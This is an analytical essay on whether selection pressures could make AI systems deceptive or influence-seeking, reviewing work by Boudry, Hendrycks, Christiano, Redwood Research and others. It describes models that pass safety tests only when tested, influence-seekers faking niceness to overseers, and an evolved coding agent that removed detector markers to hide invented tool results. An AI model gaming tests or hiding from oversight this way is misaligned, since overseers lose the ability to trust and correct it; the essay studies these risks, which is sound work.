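Müller and his co-authors first object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single party controlling the selection. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. Müller and his co-authors write, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

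Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages through separate, often unconscious decisions, without central planning. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

The point about tastes has some force, but only where tastes differ. If half of all users want a terse assistant and half want a chatty one, neither kind takes over. But nearly everyone who runs an agent wants it to finish the job without constant help, and a shared preference like that pushes every lineage the same way, no matter how many people do the choosing. Boudry also concedes something by mentioning unconscious decisions, because in unconscious selection people change a breed in ways they never intended.

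Müller and his co-authors argue that selection also happens at several stages of a system's life. A company may select for docility, but platforms may later favour whatever holds attention or slips past filters. Attackers favour offensive skill, and markets can reward an early release over a safe one. Later stages can therefore bring back traits that the company had selected against. Boudry accepts that this happens and may do harm, but he denies that it is blind. He says people breed such systems for what they themselves value, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

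Cigarettes are an easy case because the companies wanted their customers addicted. A platform that keeps whichever chatbot holds attention longest need not want its users to stop deciding things for themselves, and may never measure whether they have. If they do stop, the platform has selected for dependence blindly, even though it selected for attention on purpose. Boudry and Friederich nearly concede this when they write that market competition can have aggregate results that no participant intended. But Boudry mainly defends the narrower claim that such markets will not produce an AI with a drive to dominate, and the objection about later stages does little to weaken that claim.

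A further disagreement is over which traits AI developers select for. A figure from the PNAS paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI developers with farmers, who have selected animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans keep control because their own cognitive ability is greater.

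The biology is less tidy than the figure suggests, since people bred many dogs for obedience, which greatly affects control. Boudry points to chess programs, which decades of selection for better play have taken far beyond any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He thinks a wish to dominate must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess suits his argument because skill at it doesn't help a program get around an overseer, whereas skill at writing software or persuading people might. Developers select for those abilities and for obedience at the same time, and we can't tell from dogs or chess programs whether obedience will keep up with the abilities.

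In 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case with a short reply, in which Müller and colleagues concentrate on testing. They argue that evaluators of a very complex system can examine only its "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which limits their chances of finding rare catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports this. A failure that occurs once in a million uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, yet it would happen about ten times a day in a system with ten million daily uses.

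Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behavior for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but the method sometimes went wrong. His joint paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous. Breeders could learn from a poisonous potato because it made only a few people ill and everyone could see why. The method works less well if the first visible failure is very large, or if nobody can trace the damage to its cause.

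The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whatever its origin, gives a system leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive, because they pick up the appearance from human writing and have no self that stands to gain. This disagreement about the model's inner life hardly matters for the second premise, because if the appearance misleads the people who select AI systems, they will keep the wrong ones either way.

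### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, sides with Boudry. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that people who expect AI to behave like a creature have misjudged what selection acts on. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no offspring, so all of its mental capacities evolved to serve survival and reproduction.

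In AI development, selection acts on parts and methods. Training keeps the parameters that reduce errors on set tasks. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and the data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of this rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even a failed intermediate version is useful, because its errors determine the next adjustment. Often there is no single system to preserve, because a product may consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then shut down. Drexler concludes that AI will by default respond to requests without developing goals of its own.

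The blogger bturtel in effect replies, in *Darwin's LLMs*, that evolution doesn't copy whole organisms either. It copies genes, and bodies are only their vehicles. In AI, the equivalent of a gene would be a trait or a pattern of weights that makes developers more likely to copy the model carrying it. Drexler's main point still holds, though. A gene usually spreads by keeping a body alive long enough to breed, while a pattern of weights spreads by being useful to a developer, and there is no obvious reason why selection for usefulness would create a fear of death.

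This is strong evidence against an evolved drive to survive, and it makes the evolved-strategist reading harder to believe, at least if the strategist is supposed to emerge from ordinary development. It weakens the no-strategist reading far less, and Drexler himself offers a version of that reading. He worries most about evolution towards "pleasing humans", with catastrophic effects on people's judgment and ability to act. He compares it to social media algorithms, which did what their makers selected them to do and still spread addiction and polarization.

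Drexler's argument also fits laboratories better than markets. A model does not have to earn money during training, but an AI-run company would, and if it failed to cover its costs, it would close and all its habits would end with it. He acknowledges this in a note, listing profit-seeking by AI or corporate entities among the ways self-preserving behaviour could arise.

### Weeds that pass for crops

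There is no sharp line between breeding and ecology, and Rana and Singh complain that regulators can do little with the distinction until it has measurable thresholds. A rougher test is to ask who, in a particular case, could have chosen otherwise and what they would have lost by doing so.

Farmers who weed by hand pull up whatever does not look like the crop. The plants they miss set seed, and over the generations the weed comes to resemble the crop. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives the example of false flax, which is similar to cultivated flax in appearance, seed size and time to maturity. Some barnyard grass resembles rice in the same way. The farmers pulled weeds deliberately, but none of them wanted the weeds to look more like the crop.

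Weeding can quickly make weeds that look like the crop more common. Suppose that one weed in 10,000 looks like the crop, and that a farmer misses 80% of these lookalikes but only 20% of other weeds. If all surviving weeds produce the same number of seeds, the ratio of lookalikes to other weeds quadruples each season, and lookalikes are the majority after seven seasons.

*Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* describes how Indian rice growers, whose fields had a serious wild rice problem, switched to a purple-leaved variety so they could pull out anything green. Within 20 years, so many weeds had picked up the purple-leaf gene from the crop that growers could no longer rely on leaf colour to identify them.

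The farmers could have stopped weeding, but the crop losses would have been ruinous. Competition from barnyard grass can cut rice yields by up to 50–70%, according to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, and weedkillers have led to resistant populations around the world. So the farmers had foresight and good reasons for their choices, but no practical way to avoid the result.

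Boudry could fairly answer that weeds were never domesticated, since farmers controlled the breeding of rice and not of the grass beside it. But some weeds descend from crops. *Italian weedy rice* reports that weeds may evolve when a wild relative crosses with the crop, or when the crop itself mutates and takes up a "weedy lifestyle". Some weedy rice looks just like cultivated rice except that it sheds its seed, and *Escape to Ferality* reports that re-seeding fields with previously grown rice in Malaysia has favoured such plants. The farmers there sowed the seed themselves, so they controlled reproduction in the ordinary sense, yet they passed on a trait they didn't want because it was hard to see when they chose the seed.

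### A firm that must automate or fail

Hendrycks expects competition to push both companies and nations to hand decisions to AI. Imagine a freight company that charges $100 a load and spends $96, including $6 to pay people who check its AI's decisions. A rival drops the checks, cuts its price to $95 and still makes $5 a load. The first company can drop its checks too. If it keeps them, it must either match the rival's price and lose $1 a load or hold its own price and lose customers, so its managers can refuse to drop the checks only by risking the company's survival.

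Customers could pay the extra $5, but most of the benefit each one paid for would go to other people. A government could do better by requiring every company to do the checks. No company would then lose business to a less careful rival, and freight prices would rise by about 5%. In this example, only someone outside the market could choose otherwise so cheaply. When the competitors are states, no government stands above them, so they would need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep.

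Boudry and Friederich cite history against the gloomier conclusion. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines that cut corners on safety risked their reputations, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would lower its safety standards. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, regulation contributed to the improvement in both industries, so these are mainly examples of regulated markets.

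They also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. Rules for reactors can target a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose system can go wrong in ways no one has listed. Passengers also learn of a plane crash within hours and know which airline to avoid, but when a company gradually stops checking its AI, outsiders see only that its prices are lower.

### A model retrained after bad behaviour

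Boudry's argument is strongest when a laboratory finds its model misbehaving and retrains it. He calls this "domestication working as advertised". He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the race to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for aligning them. In terms of the Price equation, retraining works through transmission and withdrawing a model works through selection. The laboratory controls both, and it chose with the result in view when it could have chosen otherwise, so the second premise is false for faults of this kind.

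How far human choice keeps the selection from being blind depends on the test the laboratory uses. Suppose it makes 100 retrained versions of a model that sometimes lies to its users. Twenty have stopped lying, one has stopped only in situations that resemble the test, and 79 still lie during the test. The laboratory discards those 79 and releases one of the other 21. The chance that users get an honest model has risen from 20% to 95%, a great improvement that Boudry would predict. The chance that they get the model with the hidden fault has also risen, from 1% to nearly 5%.

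The same decision caused both increases, though no one at the laboratory wanted the second. A different kind of test might catch the one that differs from the others, if someone thought to design it. Otherwise the laboratory could hold the model back until its staff understood the fault, and lose sales to its rivals.

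## Which traits selection would favour

A laboratory that discards every model it catches misbehaving can unintentionally make well-hidden faults more common. The argument's third premise, that selection favours influence-gaining traits in general, is broader, so supporting it requires explaining why people keep and copy some AI systems rather than others.

### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks makes the broadest case. He calls behaviour selfish when it helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. In one of his examples, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. The lions don't have to understand this for selection to favour it. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself and would not last. An AI that takes over someone's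 job often behaves selfishly in the same sense, without any intent to harm.

Several traits could give an AI system this kind of advantage. One is real usefulness, which Hendrycks includes. But a system can also win users by merely seeming useful, for instance by telling them what they already believe. A system that a company relies on for its daily operations is harder to switch off than a self-contained one, so it is more likely to stay in use. Looser rules may also help. Some companies might tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. Even if an agent with the looser instruction seldom breaks the law, it has all the options of a law-abiding agent plus some illegal ones.

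Each of these traits is a plausible advantage if everything else is equal, but it may not be. Suppose a supplier starts the year with 100 deployments that are hard to switch off and 100 that are easy. Customers remove 10 of the hard ones and 30 of the easy ones, which leaves 90 and 70. If every two survivors lead to one new deployment of the same kind, the year ends with 135 hard-to-remove deployments and 105 easy ones, so the trait has spread. But if buyers warn one another about the hard-to-remove system, and it then takes more than six of its survivors to produce one new deployment, the year ends with fewer than 105 of them and the trait becomes less common. In that case, the same trait helps existing deployments survive but reduces the number of new ones, and Hendrycks does not estimate which effect is larger.

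*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts the opposite. Like Boudry and Friederich, it argues that selection would not favour a drive to dominate. People select AI for usefulness, so on this account it should turn out submissive or sycophantic, pleasing its users instead of exploiting them. The danger is then that chatbots confirm people in unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. Hendrycks also expects sycophancy, as a way of seeming useful, so the two sides disagree about whether anything worse would spread with it. A sycophantic AI has some influence over the people who take its advice, though it mostly encourages them to do what they already wanted.

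### Kinship and reciprocity

Natural selection has also produced plenty of generous behaviour. Vampire bats, for example, regularly regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks therefore goes through the main explanations of such behaviour and asks whether any of them would protect humans from selfish AI.

A gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives tend to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, this happens when the extra offspring the recipient gains, multiplied by relatedness, exceed the offspring the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sibling must gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. A human and an AI have a relatedness of zero, so no benefit is large enough to meet the condition. Hendrycks points out that people are far more closely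 related to cows than to AI, and few would want AI to treat them the way people treat cows. Copies of the same model, however, are as closely related as identical twins. If kin selection operated among AI systems at all, it would probably lead them to favour one another over people.

Reciprocity can lead unrelated individuals to cooperate. One helps another to get a favour in return, or to earn a reputation that brings help from others. This works only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks thinks humans will have little to offer once AI is far more capable than they are, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. AI systems could still trade favours among themselves. Group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete quarrelsome ones, also might not favour cooperation with humans. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but are vicious to others, and a group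 of AI systems will do at least as well without humans unless humans add something to it.

Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent AI would simply be more moral. Greater intelligence would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He does not rule out any of these conditions, but he would not stake humanity's future on them.

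The comparison with ravens fits a world in which AI no longer needs people, and the selection argument is incomplete without an explanation of how that world comes about. Until then, people supply the electricity, chips and money, and can choose which systems get them. The kinship argument has a similar gap, because reciprocity can take the place of shared genes in Hamilton's rule. If people reliably return help to the systems that helped them, selection can favour helping even between complete strangers. Whether the benefit is large enough for this depends on quantities that Hendrycks does not try to estimate.

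### Patterns that seek influence

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If such a pattern appears in a large system, it tends to grow until competition or deliberate suppression stops it. One could arise from AI training, or from engineers trying to improve an automated company by trial and error. This argument doesn't require an estimate of costs and benefits.

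Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He also sees some reason for hope, because training changes a successful system a little at a time, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal while it is still too crude for influence-seeking to earn good scores. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

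Once influence-seeking behaviour has arisen, it may be very hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming so becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Overseers can catch systems that are faking this only while the overseers understand something those systems do not. If the overseers are AI systems, the same pressure applies to them.

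How common influence-seekers become depends heavily on how often overseers correct them. Suppose that 1% of ordinary lineages turn into influence-seekers in each generation, and that influence-seekers leave exactly as many successors as the rest. If overseers find and correct half of the influence-seekers each generation, their share of the population settles at about 2%. If overseers find and correct only 1%, it eventually reaches 50%. This rise comes entirely from the transmission term of the Price equation, not from selection.

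### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, develops the idea by considering what a trained system would want. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection. One kind, the reward-seeker, wants a high score on the current training episode (a set of actions that share a single score). Another, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system that does the work after release, even if that means a lower score. A schemer, by contrast, wants to be selected only as a means to some long-term goal.

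All of these systems would behave almost ideally in training, and so would a system with a jumble of narrower motives that happened to produce the right behaviour. Selection acts on behaviour and cannot distinguish between them, so something else must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that simplicity does. Training may reinforce a single goal more often if it applies in every situation. A schemer's goal is simple too, but the schemer also needs a rule to seek selection only while this serves its long-term goal. Training never exercises that rule, so it might gradually disappear, leaving a system that seeks selection for its own sake.

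This supports the third premise less than it might seem to, because a system that sincerely wanted to help could score just as well. Selection would favour a fitness-seeker over that system only if the scoring had flaws that the helpful system declined to exploit. Real scoring has flaws, but developers can partly make up for them through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training to exploit the flaws. A model that merely follows instructions can then score about as well as one that seeks reward.

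Selection matters more when developers try to get rid of the misaligned models they notice. One test is to honestly offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even if it knew the developers would then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker would decline because it wants to be released. Developers who keep discarding or retraining the models that fail may end up with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that no longer believe the offer. Redwood Research thinks competition could push developers to do this, since otherwise they would have to release a visibly misaligned model or lose the race.

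This partly answers Drexler, who argued that training does not reward a system for continuing to exist. An influence-seeker would only need to want the job, not to fear death. But Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real motives to be much more mixed than these types.

### AI systems that design their successors

Harris, of University College London, proves theorems about programs that write their own successors, rather than reasoning about motives. The possible programs form a tree with the first program at its root. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. In biology, by contrast, a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

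In each generation, humans set each program's fitness through the computing power they give its descendants. The program then designs successors, and its code alone determines the probability of each possible successor. To calculate the next generation, one multiplies each program's population by its fitness and divides the result among its possible successors according to those probabilities.

Average fitness does not have to rise. If every program has exactly one possible successor, evolution follows a single path, and fitness along that path can fall towards zero because humans have no better program to choose. A line of programs that leads early can also fall behind later. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is ahead by 3 to 2. After two it is behind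 by 3 to 4, and after ten by 3 to 1,024. The growth rate of a whole line of descent, which Harris calls its lineage exponent, matters more in the long run than the fitness of the program that founded it.

Harris proves that fitness rises to its maximum under two further assumptions. The fitness that programs can reach must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, say 5%, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself, so the population cannot lose a good design just because its other successors are worse. Average fitness then approaches the highest level within reach, and almost all programs end up close to it. If each program has only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

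### Capability and deception together

To apply this to deception, Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from what a program can really do and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. If average total fitness approaches its maximum, each part must approach its own maximum. Suppose capability can bring a program up to 10 units of computing power and deception up to 2. The average then approaches 12 units, which an honest program can't reach because capability alone brings at most 10.

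Besides the locked copies and the upper limit, this result requires capability and deception to be independent. A program can have any amount of either, and deceptive programs are as good as honest ones at designing capable successors. Honest programs would win if each unit a program gained through deception reduced its capability by more than one unit, or if evaluators usually caught deceivers and cut their computing power. Harris assumes that deception gives programs an advantage and works out how fully selection would then favour it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a drift towards deception among competing language-model agents, even where honest strategies remained viable.

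He proposes to remedy this by taking human judgement out of reproduction. Programs would receive computing power according to their results on well-defined computational tasks, so selection would no longer favour those that deceive human evaluators. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking.

The remedy suits work that a computer can check, but for other work it risks Christiano's gradual failure, the pursuit of whatever is easy to measure. Automatic scoring also gives little protection when it measures good behaviour. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers already rely mainly on automated tests to measure alignment, and that benchmark results dominate decisions about which models to release. In its simulation, a model's beliefs affect both its test results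 and its real-world value, but only the test results determine how much it contributes to the next generation. A belief can therefore spread because it tests well, even if it does harm in use.

Harris leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and his programs do not adapt their designs to what humans do. The tree also excludes merging code from different lineages, although developers do merge models. He presents his conclusions as provisional for these reasons.

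### Shared failures and human repair

In Harris's model, humans decide how much every program reproduces. In Lo and Zhao's model of interacting human and AI populations, humans have a more limited role, helping some AI systems recover after a failure. Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour AI that helps humans even though helping takes resources it could have used to multiply.

The individuals in the model are instances. Each is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances in the same lineage inherit the same policy. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an instance either provides a service to humans and multiplies less, or puts all its resources into multiplying. The policy sets the probability of helping, and this probability is the trait that evolves.

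In a normal generation, helpful instances leave fewer successors. Occasionally, however, a shared failure hits every instance of a lineage at once, for example because of a flaw in their common weights or a loss of power. Humans then try to restore the instances that helped them, with some mistakes, and the lineage may also be able to repair itself. If humans offer no rewards in normal generations, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

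f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the probability of helping in the lineage that grows fastest in the long run.
- p is the probability that a generation brings a shared failure.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of the successors an instance would otherwise leave in a normal generation.
- s is targeting accuracy, the probability that humans restore an instance that helped. They restore an instance that did not help with probability 1 − s.
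- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 if humans never make a mistake and 0 if they choose at random.
- k is the lineage's capacity for self-repair divided by human restoration capacity, with both measured in successors per instance.

The favoured share is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance against a shared failure. The formula subtracts one amount for human restoration that reaches unhelpful instances by mistake, and another for self-repair, which makes the insurance less necessary.

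Suppose the chance of a shared failure is 5% and the loss from helping is 10%. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, there is nothing to subtract, so the favoured share is 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

A half-and-half policy does best in an example where lineages run for 20 generations and all face the same failure in one of them. An unhelpful instance leaves two successors in a normal generation, and each instance that humans restore after the failure leaves one. A lineage that never helps dies out at the failure. A lineage that always helps loses nothing in the failure but multiplies by only 1.8 in each of the other 19 generations. A lineage that helps half the time loses half its instances in the failure but multiplies by 1.9 in each of the other generations, and it ends about 40% larger than the lineage that always helps. A lineage that helps 10% of the time multiplies by 1.98 but loses nine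 tenths of its instances in the failure, and it ends less than half as large as the half-and-half lineage.

If the lineage can repair itself at 30% of human restoration capacity, the formula subtracts 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285, and the favoured share drops to 21.5%. If it cannot repair itself but targeting accuracy is only 80%, r is 0.6 and the formula subtracts 0.95 × 0.2/0.6, or about 0.317, which leaves 18.3%. With 30% self-repair and 80% accuracy, the favoured share is zero.

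### What these percentages depend on

The failures have to hit a whole lineage at once. If they struck instances separately but equally often overall, only the average number of successors would matter. With the successor numbers in the 20-generation example, helping would add an average of 0.05 successors per instance and take away 0.19, so selection would favour no helping at all.

Copies of the same model also have to choose independently of one another. Lo and Zhao analyse the opposite extreme, where every instance of a lineage makes the same choice in each generation. The lineage then can't protect itself by mixing choices, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. The last column here applies their condition to the same figures.

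| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, relative to human restoration | Favoured share if copies choose separately | Favoured share if copies choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 30% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 80% | none | 18.3% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Real copies of a model share their weights and often behave alike, so the true figures may be closer to the last column than to the one beside it.

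The assumption that people offer no rewards in normal generations matters even more. Suppose they also give the instances they judge helpful a reward worth a fraction B of normal yield. If r × B is at least c, selection favours always helping. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human targeting in place of relatedness. At 80% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward of about 17% is enough. So reciprocity could protect humans as long as they have rewards to give and can tell which systems deserve them.

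Lo and Zhao have in mind help that benefits people in general, such as public-health services. Customers already pay for useful work, but this doesn't show that the condition is easy to meet, because they pay for services they receive themselves. Competing lineages all gain from a healthier and more capable human population, including those that contributed nothing to it. If humans then restore instances at random, the favoured share is zero, however much good the helpful ones have done.

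The model supports the third premise most directly when lineages can also evolve to spend part of their yield on their own repair capacity. Suppose targeting is perfect, full helping takes 10% of yield, and each restored instance leaves one successor. Each unit of yield spent on helping then brings in ten units of human restoration. Once a unit spent on self-repair brings in more than ten, selection favours shifting to self-repair the 5% of yield that had gone to helping, and helping drops from 50% to zero in one step.

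Population growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If the number of instances doubles while total human restoration capacity stays the same, each instance gets half as much human help. Self-repair that equalled 30% of human capacity per instance then equals 60%. With a 5% failure chance and a 10% cost, the favoured share reaches zero once self-repair equals about 53%. The ability to recover without people is an influence-gaining trait because it removes people's say over which systems survive a failure, and here it can spread without any planning by AI.

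### How much power a favoured trait brings

A trait can spread to every AI system and still be too weak to disempower anyone. Lo and Zhao distinguish the share of helpful activity that selection favours from the share that humans need to survive. In their model, helpful activity makes the human population grow, unhelpful activity makes it shrink, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If an unhelpful action does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, and AI's effect on human growth can become very large, humans need about one third of AI activity to be helpful. A favoured share of 50% would be enough, but 21.5% or 18.3% would not.

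Even then, humans die out only if the AI population can outgrow them without their help. In the 18.3% case, the lineage cannot repair itself. If a smaller human population could restore fewer instances, each failure would destroy more of the AI population as people declined, and the pressure on humans would ease before they died out. This gives some protection against extinction, but humans could lose control of their societies long before their numbers were in danger.

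Lo and Zhao also assume that unhelpful instances, which they define as those that only multiply, reduce human growth, but they don't specify how. No one knows realistic values for the model's parameters. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges chosen for illustration, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. The share that selection favours exceeded the required share in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% of normal yield raised this to 36.4%. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, and a population may take many generations to reach the share that selection favours.

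Selection also stops strengthening any influence-gaining trait once a stronger version would produce no more copies. Cuckoos, for example, deceive other birds very effectively, but the deception has never gone much further than getting their chicks fed. Similarly, a deployment that customers never remove cannot become any harder to remove, and selection would favour it taking over the company's hiring as well only if that led to further copies. Redwood Research allows that some influence-seekers might be satisfied with a modest role, such as reviewing code alongside other AI systems, although continued selection could eventually produce ones that want the most important work.

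Money and computing power are less likely to reach such a limit, because an agent can use them to run more copies of itself, which can bring in more of both. An agent that could spend its earnings this way would therefore have the kind of trait that Hendrycks's argument depends on, at least until its owner noticed the spending and stopped it.

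## What has evolved in experiments and among deployed systems

Arguments about which traits selection would favour depend on quantities that are hard to estimate, such as how much an agent gains by earning money for itself. Experiments can at least show what happens when AI systems vary, inherit traits and compete. To support the third premise fully, an experiment would have to show that a trait passes from a system to its copies, that systems with the trait leave more copies, and that the trait gives them some control over people's resources or decisions. Several studies presented as evolution describe behaviour that the model already had when the experiment began.

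### Parasites and cheats in digital worlds

The oldest evidence comes from programs far simpler than a language model. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the rules and the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved ways to capture the parasites' processing time. Boudry accepts Tierra as a case of evolution without human oversight, including deception and arms races, but he notes that such worlds stay safely inside a sandbox.

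Tierra's programs mostly got shorter. Short programs take less time to copy, and Tierra had no separate reward for doing anything more complicated, so one line of self-copying programs shrank to 22 instructions. Avida, a later system, rewarded programs with extra processing time for performing logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that the hardest operation on Avida's list evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when they weren't. Complexity grew where the researchers had rewarded simpler steps toward it, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that selection alone will build a complicated design from scratch.

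Blind selection has produced programs that cheat on tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020) collects cases from the work of Joel Lehman and dozens of other researchers. In one, evolved programs earned points for matching target outputs stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave full marks to that program and its peers.

In another case, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Some programs evolved to perform the operations that sped up their copying only part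 of the time, so some of them passed the test. The programs had no awareness of the test. Ofria's filter had removed every fast copier except those that happened to copy slowly while being tested, and a laboratory can do the same when it discards models that fail a safety test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have since evolved programs that write software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent. The language model inside it stayed fixed, so only the code around the model could evolve, including the agent's tools and working routines.

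In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. Usually, a separate reasoning model read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed an improvement, which the parent then made to its own code. The resulting child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit software. Even low scorers had some chance of becoming parents, which mattered because the line leading to the best agent included two temporary drops in score.

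The best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains persisted when the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used during the evolution. With it, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The advantage therefore came from the inherited code, which had gained more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

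The agents might have achieved this by reasoning about their mistakes, with selection playing only a small part. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested that possibility using the project's public logs. If an agent learned from the failure it was shown, its child should have been more likely to succeed at that task than at the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 modifications, children succeeded at that task 8.3% of the time and at the others 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign of targeted repair. A typical modification on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

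He then simulated the process with edits that had no effect on average but kept the measured spread of good and bad results. Selection alone brought the best simulated agent to a median score of 51%, almost exactly what the real system had reached. In a version of the real experiment where each working child replaced its parent regardless of score, the best result in 80 rounds was 23.3%. Because the simulation took its settings from the same logs, it shows that selection could have produced the gains but doesn't rule out other contributions. It is still good evidence that selection can produce large gains from edits that are barely better than random.

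Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on the problem of faked tool use, where the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. To detect this, they had the software add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was faking. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for showing no fakes and one for using tools every time.

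One descendant, number 114 in the archive, got the full 2 points after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing tool results undetected. Another agent made a real improvement but scored only 1.67. The system is more likely to choose agents with higher scores as parents.

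The altered code can be explained without an intention to cheat. A comment in it describes a switch from text markers to a structured record, which a programmer might make as routine tidying. The agents also could not see the checking code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when they could. In a similar mathematical result, Lo and Zhao show that if the test measures the wrong thing, searching through more variants only gets a system to the wrong answer sooner.

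Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and wrote the rules for picking parents, and the agents could not change those rules. They directed selection toward high scores, but nobody had selected for removing markers. They discovered the removal by reading the code. The agents worked in a sandbox with time limits, and the researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in them. Agent 114 gained an entry in an archive, which falls far short of influence over people.

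### A market for arithmetic

The market experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separates inheritance from prior behaviour more cleanly. Twenty agents answered multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

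In the first market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the second, wrong answers had no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short chunk of text) they wrote. A third group had no money. In that group, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, to see what effect rewording the prompts would have without selection. The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been trying to win.

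Over ten runs of each kind, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for text. Without selection, it rose from 38% to 67%, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. So if rewording alone had any effect, it made the agents more accurate, and selection in the market that charged for text had to overcome that effect.

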